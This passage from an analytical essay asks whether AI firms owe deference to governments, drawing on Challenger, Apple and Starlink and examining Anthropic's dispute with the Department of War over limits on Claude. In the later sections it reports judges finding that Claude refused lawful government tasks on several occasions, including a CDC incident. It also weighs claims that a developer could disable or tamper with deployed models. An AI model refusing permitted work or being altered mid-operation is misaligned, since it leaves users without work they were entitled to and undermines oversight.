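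Experts are more likely to act secretly if open dissent ruins their careers. After McDonald and Boisjoly testified, Morton Thiokol demoted McDonald and put Boisjoly on leave. Congressman Edward Markey then threatened to bar the company from government contracts unless it reinstated them. The company made McDonald a vice president and put him in charge of redesigning the boosters, but Boisjoly never went back.

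## Do AI firms owe the same deference as expert advisers?

Morton Thiokol advised NASA on the safety of boosters it was also selling to NASA. An AI firm that advises a government about its own models is in a similar position, but it often keeps more control because it can change, restrict or withdraw a model after the government has started using it.

An AI firm's executives have no better claim than an epidemiologist to make political value judgements for the public. Voters did not elect them and cannot dismiss them. Whether they owe officials more or less deference than an adviser does depends on five differences between a firm and a scientist in a government ministry.

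### Five differences from a government scientist

| How the firm differs | Duty to let officials decide | Duty to help them |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody appointed it to advise | Slightly stronger | Weaker |
| It profits from the decision | Stronger | Little changed |
| It owns the product | Unchanged | Weaker, until others rely on the product |
| It knows things the state does not | Unchanged | Stronger, but only as a duty to share facts |
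| It may come to rival public bodies | Stronger | Stronger |

Weber's rule for civil servants applies to the epidemiologist because she accepted a post that includes serving ministers she disagrees with. An AI firm has accepted no such post, so it owes officials only the help that its contracts and the law require, at least while officials can find help elsewhere. But the firm also has less claim than a central bank to make political value judgements, because nobody has delegated public power to it.

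A firm that earns money when a government adopts its model has a reason to exaggerate the model's benefits and reliability. This strengthens the case for leaving the value judgement to someone else and for letting outside auditors check the firm's technical claims. A firm can also benefit from caution, since a strict policy may attract customers or burden smaller rivals. Giving up revenue by refusing a contract is some evidence that a firm is sincere, but not that its judgement is correct.

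Ownership matters because a firm can withhold its model, whereas the epidemiologist cannot take the ministry's data with her when she resigns. Ownership also gives the firm power over customers who already depend on it. Averre (2026), in *How Ukraine is using SpaceX to escape Elon Musk*, contrasts a tank or an artillery shell with a satellite connection, whose owner continues to control where, when and how it works. A firm that provides such a service is like the anaesthetist in the middle of an operation, and should usually give notice before it stops.

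Private knowledge gives a firm no authority on values, but a minister cannot weigh a risk he has not heard about. A ministry already has its own scientists' results but not a firm's, so the firm has to make more effort to disclose what it knows. In October 2026, US officials complained that Anthropic had failed to do this. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attended a gathering with President Trump in late September without disclosing safety incidents in which the company's models had affected government websites. The company told officials on 8 October. "They were hiding the ball," one official said. Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies once its reviews were complete. A firm may well need time to establish what happened, but it can give a provisional warning in the meantime.

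The last difference is how much power a firm may have. If its refusal can stop a government from carrying out a policy, its executives' value judgements bind the public much as a minister's do, and the arguments from equality and accountability apply to them about as strongly.

### Friedman's unelected civil servants

The American economist Milton Friedman thought that executives who pursue social aims take over a job that belongs to government. Friedman (1970), in *A Friedman doctrine*, argued roughly as follows:

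1. A company's executives work for its owners, who generally want as much profit as possible within the rules of society.
2. Executives who give up profit for a social aim are spending other people's money. It comes from the owners, from customers through higher prices, or from employees through lower wages.
3. In effect, they are imposing a tax and deciding how to spend it, which are functions of government.
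4. People who perform those functions should be chosen through a political process, but shareholders choose executives to run a business.
5. So executives should not pursue social aims at their company's expense.

Friedman added that executives would probably do the job badly. Someone who is good at making and selling a product has no special knowledge of how to reduce inflation, for example, or how much of the cost a single company should bear.

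Suppose an AI firm turns down a contract that would have earned $50 million in profit (an invented figure) because the customer wants to use its model for mass surveillance. On Friedman's argument, the executives have spent $50 million of the owners' money on their own surveillance policy.

They could answer with concessions that Friedman himself made. Owners may set up a corporation for a purpose other than profit, such as running a hospital. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. The refusal might also be good business, if accepting the contract would drive away staff and customers worth more than $50 million. Friedman did not object to such decisions, although he disliked executives calling them social responsibility. He also wanted companies to obey "ethical custom" as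 well as the law. That would allow them to refuse to do what almost everyone thinks wrong, but it gives little guidance when the public is divided.

The comparison with taxation is the weakest step in the argument. People cannot opt out of a tax, but if they dislike a firm's policy, a shareholder can sell the shares and a customer can take the $50 million of business to a competitor. The comparison is much stronger when there is no competitor. Friedman recognised this when he allowed individual owners to follow their consciences. They spend their own money, and they tend to impose only minor costs on others because they rarely have monopoly power.

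Friedman's argument also gives firms no general duty to defer to officials. A firm that followed it would obey the law but reject any request from a minister that cost more than it earned. The firm could not avoid value judgements by following profit alone. *On the Social Responsibilities of Business*, a reply to Friedman, points out that product safety and pollution levels already result from companies' policy decisions. An AI firm has to decide what rate of dangerous medical advice is low enough for its model to be released. If no law sets a limit, choosing the most profitable rate is a value judgement about other people's safety.

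Friedman anticipated the objection that some problems are too urgent to wait for politics. He replied that people who say this have failed to persuade a majority and want to get by undemocratic means what they could not get democratically. This criticism is fair when a firm tries to impose its policy on everyone else, but less fair when it restricts only its own product while asking for legislation. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (September 2026) reported that technology executives were asking for rules and that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to write them.

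### Freedom of contract and market power

In most trades, sellers choose their customers and terms, within limits such as laws against discrimination. A translation agency may decline to work for an arms manufacturer, and a software company may forbid customers from using its product to spy on their spouses. Friedman described the principle behind markets as unanimity, meaning that a deal goes ahead only if both parties agree. On this view, a minister who dislikes a firm's terms is in the same position as any other customer. He can negotiate, buy from someone else or have his own staff build a substitute. If none of these works, he can ask the legislature for a law compelling the firm to supply him, which the firm can then challenge in court.

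This is a strong defence of a firm's right to refuse, and it is compatible with the deference thesis because the minister still decides what the government does. But it depends on his having an alternative. As with the ten engineers, refusals are less likely to block a policy when more suppliers could do the work. If each firm independently has a 30 percent chance of refusing a task, the chance that all of them refuse is about 0.2 percent with five firms, 9 percent with two and 30 percent with one.

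Market power depends on how hard it is for customers to switch suppliers, as well as on the number of rivals. If a ministry has built its software around one model and needs two years to replace it, the supplier can act like a monopolist for those two years even if it has many rivals. A restriction the firm announced before the sale is therefore easier to defend than one it adds later, because the ministry could have planned for it.

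Governments have market power too. Daily Asian Age's *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025), a reprint of a Reuters investigation, put the US government's contracts with Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX at about $22 billion. When Musk and Trump quarrelled in 2025, Trump threatened to end government contracts with Musk's companies. Musk threatened to decommission the spacecraft that carried American astronauts, then retracted the threat. A firm that would collapse without its government contracts is not very free to refuse a minister's terms either.

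### Apple and the locked iPhone

In December 2015, two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered an iPhone one of them had used. It had a four-digit passcode and would erase its data after ten wrong guesses, so investigators had at best about a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing the code. The phone would run only software Apple had signed. On 16 February 2016, a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would switch off the erasure and let the FBI enter codes electronically.

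Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, refused the same day. In Apple's *A Message to Our Customers* (2016), Cook wrote that the company had already given the FBI the data it held and offered its engineers' advice. But he thought the new software was too dangerous to create, because in the wrong hands it could unlock any iPhone. He also objected that the FBI was relying on the All Writs Act of 1789 instead of asking Congress for a new law. The government had a reasonable legal case, because the Supreme Court had held in 1977 that courts could use the same act to make a telephone company help record the numbers a suspect called. The government also offered to let Apple keep the software on its own premises and destroy it afterwards.

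Apple's engineers knew a great deal about the technical question of whether other people could reuse the software, but weighing that danger against the needs of a terrorism investigation was a political value judgement. Apple had a commercial interest in the outcome, since it sells phones partly on their privacy. But it argued its case in public and asked the court to cancel the order, and Congress could have overruled it at any time. An appointed official had made the demand, under a statute more than two centuries old. Apple's refusal was therefore compatible with deference, as long as it was willing to obey the courts or Congress if they decided against it.

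No court made a final ruling on the San Bernardino phone. On 21 March, the day before a hearing, the government reported that an outside party had found a possible way in, and a week later it withdrew its case because the FBI had unlocked the phone. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, in *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018), concluded that FBI leaders had honestly believed they needed Apple's help. But the head of one of the bureau's technical units had begun asking vendors for help only a few days before the court filing, and he knew one of them was almost 90 percent of the way to a solution. Apple's refusal delayed the FBI by about six weeks but did not stop it from unlocking the phone, although neither side knew at the time that the FBI would find another way in.

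### Starlink over Ukraine

SpaceX also runs Starlink, a satellite internet service that Ukraine's army has relied on since the early months of Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. The evidence about Starlink concerns three separate episodes with different facts, so it is more complicated than the common claim that it proves one businessman can decide the course of a battle.

In the best-known episode, reportedly in September 2022, Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, but they lost their connection and washed ashore. In a 2023 biography of Musk, Walter Isaacson wrote that Musk had secretly ordered engineers to turn off coverage near the coast. As Snopes (2023) recounts, Musk replied that coverage there had never been active and that he had refused an emergency request to switch it on. Isaacson then accepted that the Ukrainians had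 mistakenly believed they had coverage. The Washington Post's correction, quoted in Mediaite's *Walter Isaacson Corrects Reporting on Elon Musk Cutting Ukrainian Military’s Access*, differs slightly from Musk's account in stating that he had disabled coverage near Crimea before the attack began, then refused to activate it.

All the later accounts agree that Musk refused a request. Ukraine apparently had no substitute in time, so his refusal helped stop the attack. Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war", according to Fortune (2023). The American president and Congress, more than Ukraine's president or Musk, should decide whether an American company helps with an attack that might provoke a nuclear power. Musk later said that US sanctions had forbidden him to activate the service, and that he would have activated it if President Biden had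 directed him to. Snopes asked the US Treasury about the sanctions but had no reply by publication. Fortune reported that Musk was apparently consulting US officials at the time. If he was, and they left the choice to him, they share responsibility for it.

The second episode would be much harder to defend. Three people familiar with the order told Reuters that in late September 2022 Musk instructed a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, where Ukraine was retaking territory. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Drones lost contact, artillery units struggled to aim, and a Ukrainian military official said that an attempt to surround Russian troops at Beryslav failed as a result, though Ukraine later recaptured the town. SpaceX called the Reuters report "inaccurate" but did not specify any errors, and Musk had written a few months earlier that "we would never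 do such a thing". Reuters could not establish why Musk gave the order or how long the outage lasted. If its sources are right, he withdrew a service during an operation that depended on it, without telling the soldiers or, as far as anyone has shown, asking any government.

In October 2026, it seems to have been the US government that restricted the service. Ukrainian drones using Starshield, the military version of Starlink, began losing their connections at speeds above 160 kilometres per hour. Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026) reported that the limit fell to between 60 and 80 kilometres per hour the next day, then rose again. Averre wrote that the restrictions made some of Ukraine's most effective interceptor drones practically useless. Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House, according to The Straits Times'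 *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). But h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say* (2026) reported that a senior official denied that Trump had made the request, and that the White House called the disruption a "technical malfunction". In December, Defense One's introduction to Tucker and Lawrence's *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own* (2026) still attributed the limits to Musk.

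If the Reuters account is correct, SpaceX did what government officials wanted, but American voters cannot tell who made the decision. A firm that receives such an order should ask for it in writing from someone with the authority to give it, as a British accounting officer does with a minister.

Musk's power in all three episodes came largely from the lack of an alternative. Ukraine has begun to build one. On 1 October 2026, it used a SpaceX rocket to launch the first satellite of a planned communications network.

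### Who writes a model's values?

AI firms also make value judgements that no official has asked them about. They decide, for example, how frankly a chatbot should discuss suicide, or whether it should help a user argue for banning abortion. Firms settle many such questions by writing down principles and training their models to follow them. In January 2026, Anthropic published a 79-page "constitution" for its model Claude, which replaced a much shorter list of principles from 2023. The constitution explains the reasons for its guidance because Anthropic hopes that a model that understands them will handle unfamiliar cases better. It also gives the most weight to Anthropic's instructions, then to those of businesses that build products on Claude, then to those of users.

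The legal scholar Gilad Abiri praises the document's seriousness and its openness about Anthropic's intentions. But Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, denies that openness gives a company the right to decide. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. The principles govern how Claude treats people in dozens of countries.
2. Principles with that kind of reach need authorisation from the people they affect.
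3. Publishing a document tells those people what the company has decided, but does not make the company accountable to them.
4. So the principles lack democratic legitimacy, however wise they are.

Abiri also worries that such a thorough document makes open political questions look settled. He notes that its reach is limited, because Anthropic has said it would not necessarily train models for the US military on the same constitution.

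The second premise needs some defence. Estlund's requirement that a justification be acceptable to every qualified point of view applies to authority and coercion, and a chatbot coerces nobody. People who dislike Claude's values can use another model, just as readers can change newspapers. But a patient whose hospital uses Claude to answer questions has not chosen it, and the option to switch matters little if only a few firms make good models and their models have similar values. Abiri's argument is therefore most convincing for uses that people cannot avoid.

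When no official has decided a question, a firm has nobody to defer to, but it can still try to use the public's values, as Schroeder recommends for scientists. Anthropic tested this in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project. They invited about 1,000 Americans, a representative sample by age, gender, income and geography, to contribute principles for an AI constitution. The resulting document overlapped by roughly 50 percent with Anthropic's own version and emphasized objectivity, impartiality and accessibility more. They then trained one model on each document. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias across nine social dimensions and did equally well on language and reasoning tasks.

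Abiri concludes that public participation works, and complains that Anthropic's 2026 constitution neither mentions the experiment nor uses its lessons. The experiment suggests that ordinary people can write principles good enough to train a useful model. But a thousand Americans cannot represent users in dozens of countries, and Anthropic remained free to ignore them. Abiri wants public institutions with authority over the principles. These institutions might let citizens draft the principles. They might also interpret the principles in particular cases and require developers to train frontier models accordingly.

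Giving that authority to the government of the day would create a different danger, because officials who control how a widely used model describes their record can influence the voters who are supposed to judge them. That would weaken the accountability that justifies deferring to them. Strover (2026) recalls in *The Anthropic Pentagon Standoff and the Limits of Corporate Ethics* that the Bush administration secretly wiretapped communications without warrants in the name of an emergency, and argues that neither companies nor the state should set the terms alone.

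The danger depends on the kind of instruction. A statute requiring every chatbot to disclose that it is a machine would be public, apply to all firms alike, and leave people free to criticise the government. A private request to soften a model's answers about the president would meet none of these conditions. Purchasing rules fall in between. In July 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. A government may choose what its own staff use, but if a firm sells the same model to everyone, the government's terms could shape the answers everyone gets.

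### Officials who want AI executives to talk less

By October 2026, many politicians in Washington were tired of hearing AI executives discuss policy at all. Curi reported that members of both parties wanted the executives to stop talking about catastrophe and digital sentience and just build their products safely. Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, complained to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary". Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, objected to executives who ask the world to accept some harm in exchange for AI's benefits, and said that billionaires could not be trusted "to make decisions to keep us safe".

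Khanna's complaint follows from the deference thesis, because how much harm to accept is a political value judgement. Moreno's complaint does not follow from it, because the thesis allows experts to give their opinions, and a firm that honestly believes its product could cause a disaster would mislead officials by keeping quiet. Listeners should still remember that the firm has a commercial interest. Some regulators suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI were managing their reputations ahead of selling shares to the public.

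The same applies when firms propose laws. Anthropic faced a backlash after drafting an AI safety bill that defined a catastrophic incident as one causing at least 50 deaths. That threshold is a value judgement, and Anthropic might benefit from it, since fewer accidents count as catastrophes when the number is higher. But state laws in California and elsewhere also define AI catastrophes by numbers of deaths, and Congress remained free to choose a lower number or reject the bill. Anthropic would have shown less deference if it had quietly used the same figure to decide which incidents to report.

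## What did the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon turn on?

In autumn 2025, the US Department of War asked Anthropic to allow any lawful use of its AI model, Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. In February 2026, the government ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude and told military contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully.

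### How the talks broke down

Much of what the public knows about the dispute comes from *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a ruling that Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California issued on 27 August 2026. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic allowed them to do some things it forbade ordinary customers, such as some offensive cyber operations, but its terms for the military had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Department did not treat these exclusions as a security problem at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

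The Department asked for the wider terms during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new military platform. On 9 January 2026, the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to include an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was meanwhile exchanging draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

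The Department's suspicions grew after American forces seized the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. *Anthropic and Alignment*, a Stratechery essay by the technology analyst Ben Thompson, quotes a Semafor report about a conversation between an Anthropic official and an executive at Palantir, a contractor that supplied Claude to the military. The executive gathered that Anthropic disapproved of Claude's use in the raid, and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied objecting. Lin, describing what appears to be the same conversation, found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Department the company had no objection.

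On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said the Department had many other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it, and he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would let him exclude it from military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The Act, passed in 1950, gives the president some power to direct private industry.

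Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The government responded the next day with three measures:

- President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave agencies such as the Department of War six months to phase it out.
- Hegseth directed the Department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk.
- Hegseth also announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

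The ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic could have crippled the company. Thompson pointed out that Anthropic runs its models on computers owned by Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which all have contracts with the Department. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised the ban.

Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March, under two different statutes. The next day, Michael sent Amodei a revised draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". They did not reach a deal, and Anthropic sued on 9 March. It had to bring two cases because challenges under one of the statutes go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. On 26 March, Lin suspended the measures before her but left the Department free to switch suppliers. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation under the statute it was reviewing, according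 to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### Different grounds for the two limits

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave separate reasons for each limit. He did not oppose fully autonomous weapons in principle, and thought they might prove critical to national defence. But he wrote that today's frontier AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power them, and that the oversight they would need did not exist yet. He had offered to work with the Department to make the systems more reliable, but it had not accepted.

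Amodei's objection to mass surveillance was mainly moral and legal. He called it incompatible with democratic values and argued that where it is legal, that is only because the law has not caught up with AI. For example, the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little by itself, but AI can combine them into a picture of someone's whole life, and do this for millions of people.

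| | Fully autonomous weapons | Mass surveillance of Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Main ground for the limit | Models make too many mistakes | The practice is wrong, even where it is legal |
| Kind of judgement | Mostly technical | Mostly a value judgement |
| What Anthropic knows best | How its models fail | What its models can do with scattered data |
| Effect of a more accurate model | Weakens the objection | Leaves the objection in place, or strengthens it |

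The last row helps show the reason for each limit. Anthropic would have less reason to keep Claude out of weapons if it became much better at telling soldiers from civilians, but Amodei would presumably worry more if Claude became much better at tracking people through purchased data.

In an email to Michael on 15 January, Amodei had described both limits as technical. He wrote that they arose from Anthropic's "understanding of how these particular models behave", including their failure modes, and that the company was not second-guessing the Department's operational expertise. This is a fair description of the weapons limit. It fits the surveillance limit less well, although Anthropic raised one technical worry there, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. The company also told the Department that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply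 held values", which is not a claim about how models behave.

### Does the deference thesis condemn the limits?

Under the deference thesis, Anthropic should leave political value judgements to elected officials and act on their decisions. Hegseth is an appointed official, but Trump publicly backed his demand, so it carried an elected president's authority. No statute backed it, however, as Congress had not said how reliable an AI model must be before a weapon can fire without a human decision, or whether agencies may use AI to analyse the records they buy.

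The thesis lets Anthropic keep its view of how often Claude fails. But "not reliable enough" also implies a standard, and the Department is entitled to decide how many mistakes it will tolerate. Amodei's public statement gave no error rate, test conditions or standard. Readers could not tell whether Claude would misidentify one target in ten or one in ten thousand, so they could not separate Anthropic's findings from its attitude to risk. The Department was better placed than the public to do this, because it and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before the military uses it.

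The distinction between accepting a risk and certifying that a system is safe supports the government's position here. An "any lawful use" clause gives permission, so Anthropic could have accepted one without certifying Claude for any particular use. It could have stated in the contract that it considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and left the Department to use it at its own risk. Honesty therefore did not require Anthropic to forbid that use.

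Anthropic can still defend the weapons limit as a refusal to take part. Amodei wrote that the company would not "knowingly provide a product that puts America's warfighters and civilians at risk". A company may refuse to supply its product for a use it thinks will kill the wrong people, provided the government can go ahead without that company.

The surveillance limit depends more on this defence, because Anthropic has no special authority on how much privacy Americans should give up for security. Its technical knowledge is still relevant, since a legislator who does not know what AI can do with purchased data cannot judge whether the law is adequate. Amodei noted that members of both parties in Congress had opposed such purchases. But Congress had not banned them, and an AI company cannot treat an unpassed bill as law.

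One argument for treating mass surveillance as a special case is that a government that can track its opponents may escape the accountability that gives it a claim to deference. This worry is serious, and it explains why the limit covered Americans and not foreigners, whom Amodei was willing to help the government spy on lawfully. But people disagree about how much surveillance threatens elections. The Department also said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to a February statement by its spokesman Sean Parnell quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

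Even if the Department wanted neither use, the two sides still had reason to disagree, partly because they seem to have meant different things by "mass surveillance". Parnell meant something illegal, which an "any lawful use" clause would already exclude. Amodei also meant the analysis of legally purchased data, which the clause would allow. The surveillance limit therefore mattered only where it went further than the law, and the Department objected to a company setting limits there.

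Neither limit prevented the government from carrying out a policy with another company's model. Anthropic had announced both limits long before the dispute and offered to help the Department switch suppliers. Keeping the limits was therefore consistent with the deference thesis, as long as the Department had a real alternative.

### A veto over military operations?

Hegseth thought Anthropic wanted to do much more than decline some work, and accused it of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". His best evidence was Michael's claim that, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits.

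If a ship's crew had twenty seconds to decide whether to let an AI system fire by itself at a swarm of incoming drones, nobody would want them to telephone a technology company first. Even if there were time, the company would be making a value judgement about a particular military operation, which voters have not authorised any company to do.

Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any role in operational decisions beyond the two limits. By Michael's own account, the call was a way to get an exception, so the limit would have been stricter without it. But in one respect, a fixed limit is easier to reconcile with deference than a flexible one. The military can plan around a rule it knows in advance and use a different system where the rule applies. If it has to ask for exceptions, its plans depend on what the company decides each time.

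The government also argued that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during a war. In a memo of 2 March, Michael wrote that the company could disable the model or alter its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not, which the government did not rebut. Once the military has installed a Claude model, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. To update the model, Anthropic would have to train a new one, which the Department would test before use. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two contractual limits, so in practice the military decided for itself whether a use was within the terms.

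By the summer, the government had stopped defending the claim that Anthropic could switch Claude off. It argued instead that the company might secretly tamper with a future version. Lin thought this could be true of many software suppliers, and noted that the government had no evidence that Anthropic had tried it or planned to.

A more convincing concern is that a model may refuse a lawful order because of how its developer trained it. Anthropic trains Claude to follow written principles, so the company's value judgements can affect a military task that nobody there knows about. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that restrictions built into Claude had stopped it from performing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". Lin discussed a 2025 incident of this kind at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.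 The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model instead of the version for national security customers, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

The Department can reduce this risk through testing but cannot eliminate it, because it cannot test every order a commander might give. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, thought the designation had serious legal problems but accepted that Claude raised some concerns about the supplier's reliability. These concerns are a good reason to buy a different model, but an "any lawful use" clause would not remove them, because a contract cannot guarantee how a model will respond.

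Anthropic had argued against autonomous weapons on the grounds that Claude was too unpredictable to be allowed to kill people without supervision. Two judges in Washington suggested that the same unpredictability also gave the military reason to be wary of Anthropic. At the hearing in May, Katsas remarked that "the model is still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both inferences are reasonable, but the government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other opaque AI model.

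### Who decides what "autonomous" means?

Palmer Luckey, the founder of the military contractor Anduril, made a democratic argument for the government's position, which Thompson quotes at length. Luckey thought the limits were harder to apply than they looked. If a company allows autonomous systems for defence but not for attack, someone has to decide whether a system counts as defensive when it protects a ship taking part in an offensive, or when the navy has parked its carriers off the coast of a country that regards them as a threat. Luckey thought people whom voters can elect and remove should make these decisions, and that a company whose contract depended on the answers would be making military policy.

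This seems right about vague terms. Whether a weapon is "fully autonomous" could depend on how long an operator has to cancel a strike, or on whether a commander who approves an area in the morning has approved every target the system finds there in the afternoon. These choices are partly technical, but they also involve weighing danger to civilians against danger to soldiers.

However, Luckey's argument also applies to the word "lawful". An "any lawful use" clause still has to be interpreted, and it leaves that to the government. The Department's lawyers would normally decide what the law allows until a court disagreed, and much of what the military does in secret never reaches a court.

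One possible compromise was for Anthropic to keep its two limits but let officials decide in good faith what the words meant and explain their interpretation in writing, with a notice period if either side wanted to leave. That would have been close to how the contract already worked, since Anthropic could not see what the military was doing with Claude. It would not have satisfied Luckey, who thought no supplier's terms should limit what elected leaders may do with the military. Luckey has an interest in the outcome because he leads a company that competes for defence contracts, though that does not make him wrong.

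Wiblin (2026), in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?*, replied that democracy requires elected leaders to decide on national security. Luckey, he argued, had confused this with requiring private individuals to supply their work or products for any purpose, on whatever terms the government sets, or face destruction. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, accepted that the Department could reasonably have ended the contract and found a supplier who was easier to work with, but he objected to the penalties. He also suggested that a far-sighted secretary might welcome limits in a contract, because they could restrain a less scrupulous successor.

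Wiblin's distinction is the same as the one between refusing to take part and stopping others. It supports Anthropic's right to decline, but not the idea that the company's limits should bind a future government. A secretary of war who thinks his successors need restraining can ask Congress to pass a law.

He also cited a poll by YouGov and *The Economist*. By his account, almost twice as many Americans favoured letting AI companies limit the military's use of their tools as thought the military should be free to use them "however it wants". This makes it harder to claim that Anthropic was defying the public. But "however it wants" is broader than "for any lawful use", so some people who reject unrestricted use might accept what the Department was asking for. A poll also cannot give Amodei the Department's authority.

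### Thompson's argument from power

Thompson agreed with Luckey about democracy, but thought a more basic argument was enough. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Amodei has compared selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.
2. If AI is as powerful as that comparison implies, a company that controls it is building a power base that could rival the US military.
3. No government will tolerate an independent power of that kind on its own territory.
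4. So Anthropic must leave the final say over its models to Congress and the president, or the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei.

Thompson admitted that current models were nowhere near powerful enough to rival the military. He called the government's response extreme and did not want it to destroy Anthropic, but he argued that a company cannot say publicly that it is building something as dangerous as nuclear weapons and then expect the state to treat it like any other supplier.

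One of Wiblin's two objections is that Thompson moves from predicting what powerful governments will do to suggesting that people should accept it. The criticism is fair, since Thompson writes that "might still makes right". Estlund's question about what makes an expert the boss also applies to a government that justifies its authority only by its superior force.

Wiblin also objects that the government did not act as if it feared a private rival. A government that feared one would have proposed rules for the whole industry and asked Congress for new powers. Instead, it punished one company over a contract and signed an agreement with a competitor building much the same technology. This seems correct on the evidence from February and March, but it concerns the government's motives and does not show that Thompson's fear is misplaced.

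Thompson's argument gives Anthropic a stronger reason to obey the law than to accept every request from an official. A company that declines a contract but obeys statutes and court orders is still under the state's authority. If Hegseth had used the Defense Production Act, his demand would have been based on a statute, and Anthropic could have asked a court whether the 1950 law covered it, as Apple did with an even older law.

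Amodei and Lin both thought it inconsistent to threaten Anthropic with that act while also calling the company a security risk. Under the act, the military would have kept using Claude, whereas the designation required it to remove Claude from its systems. The two threats don't strictly contradict each other, though, because a government can depend on a product and distrust the company that makes it.

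Thompson and Amodei agreed about surveillance more than they appeared to. Thompson wrote that many protections people thought they had came from the effort spying used to take, much of which AI removes. He wanted new laws and stronger oversight, and in effect so did Amodei. They disagreed about what a company should do before Congress acts. Thompson thought it should leave the decision to the government, while Amodei thought it should decline to take part.

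### OpenAI's agreement

Late on 27 February, a few hours after Trump's announcement, OpenAI said it had reached an agreement for the Department to use its models in classified settings. Until recently, the Department could use only Anthropic's models in those settings, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Thompson quotes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement reflected two principles that sounded much like Anthropic's limits: a prohibition on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. He said the Department agreed with both and already reflected them in law and policy.

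In early March, Altman wrote that the government should make the key decisions about society and that OpenAI wanted only a voice in them. But he added that he would rather go to jail than follow an order he believed was unconstitutional.

Altman's position is close to the deference thesis, and his exception is compatible with it, since officials have no authority to give unconstitutional orders. But the exception covers orders he "believed" were unconstitutional, and he is a layperson on constitutional law. He would do better to refuse such an order provisionally and accept a court's ruling.

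If Altman's two principles only repeat existing law, they protect Americans no more than an "any lawful use" clause would. If they go further, OpenAI, like Anthropic, has set limits on the military that no legislature approved. Amodei took the first view in an internal memo, which The Information published and the government later filed in court. He told his staff that the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal was "safety theater". OpenAI had just won business that Anthropic was losing, which may have influenced his judgement.

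Wiblin noted that the government had accepted the same termination conditions from OpenAI that it had found intolerable from Anthropic a month earlier. He added that Anthropic's contract did not let the company suddenly cut off the military either. If he is right, fear of losing access in the middle of an operation does not explain why the government treated the two companies differently.

The agreement is also evidence that Anthropic's refusal was not a veto, because the Department found another supplier on the day the deadline expired. Replacing Claude took longer. The Department gave its own staff 180 days to remove it, and Amodei had promised to keep it available for as long as the change required. If OpenAI and every other leading developer had insisted on the same limits, they could have blocked a policy the government was legally free to pursue.

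### Two courts and two statutes

Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, violating the First Amendment, and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand, violating its right to due process. She also found that Hegseth had gone beyond the statute he relied on and skipped steps it required. For instance, he had to explain to Congress which milder measures he had considered, but he mentioned none in his letters.

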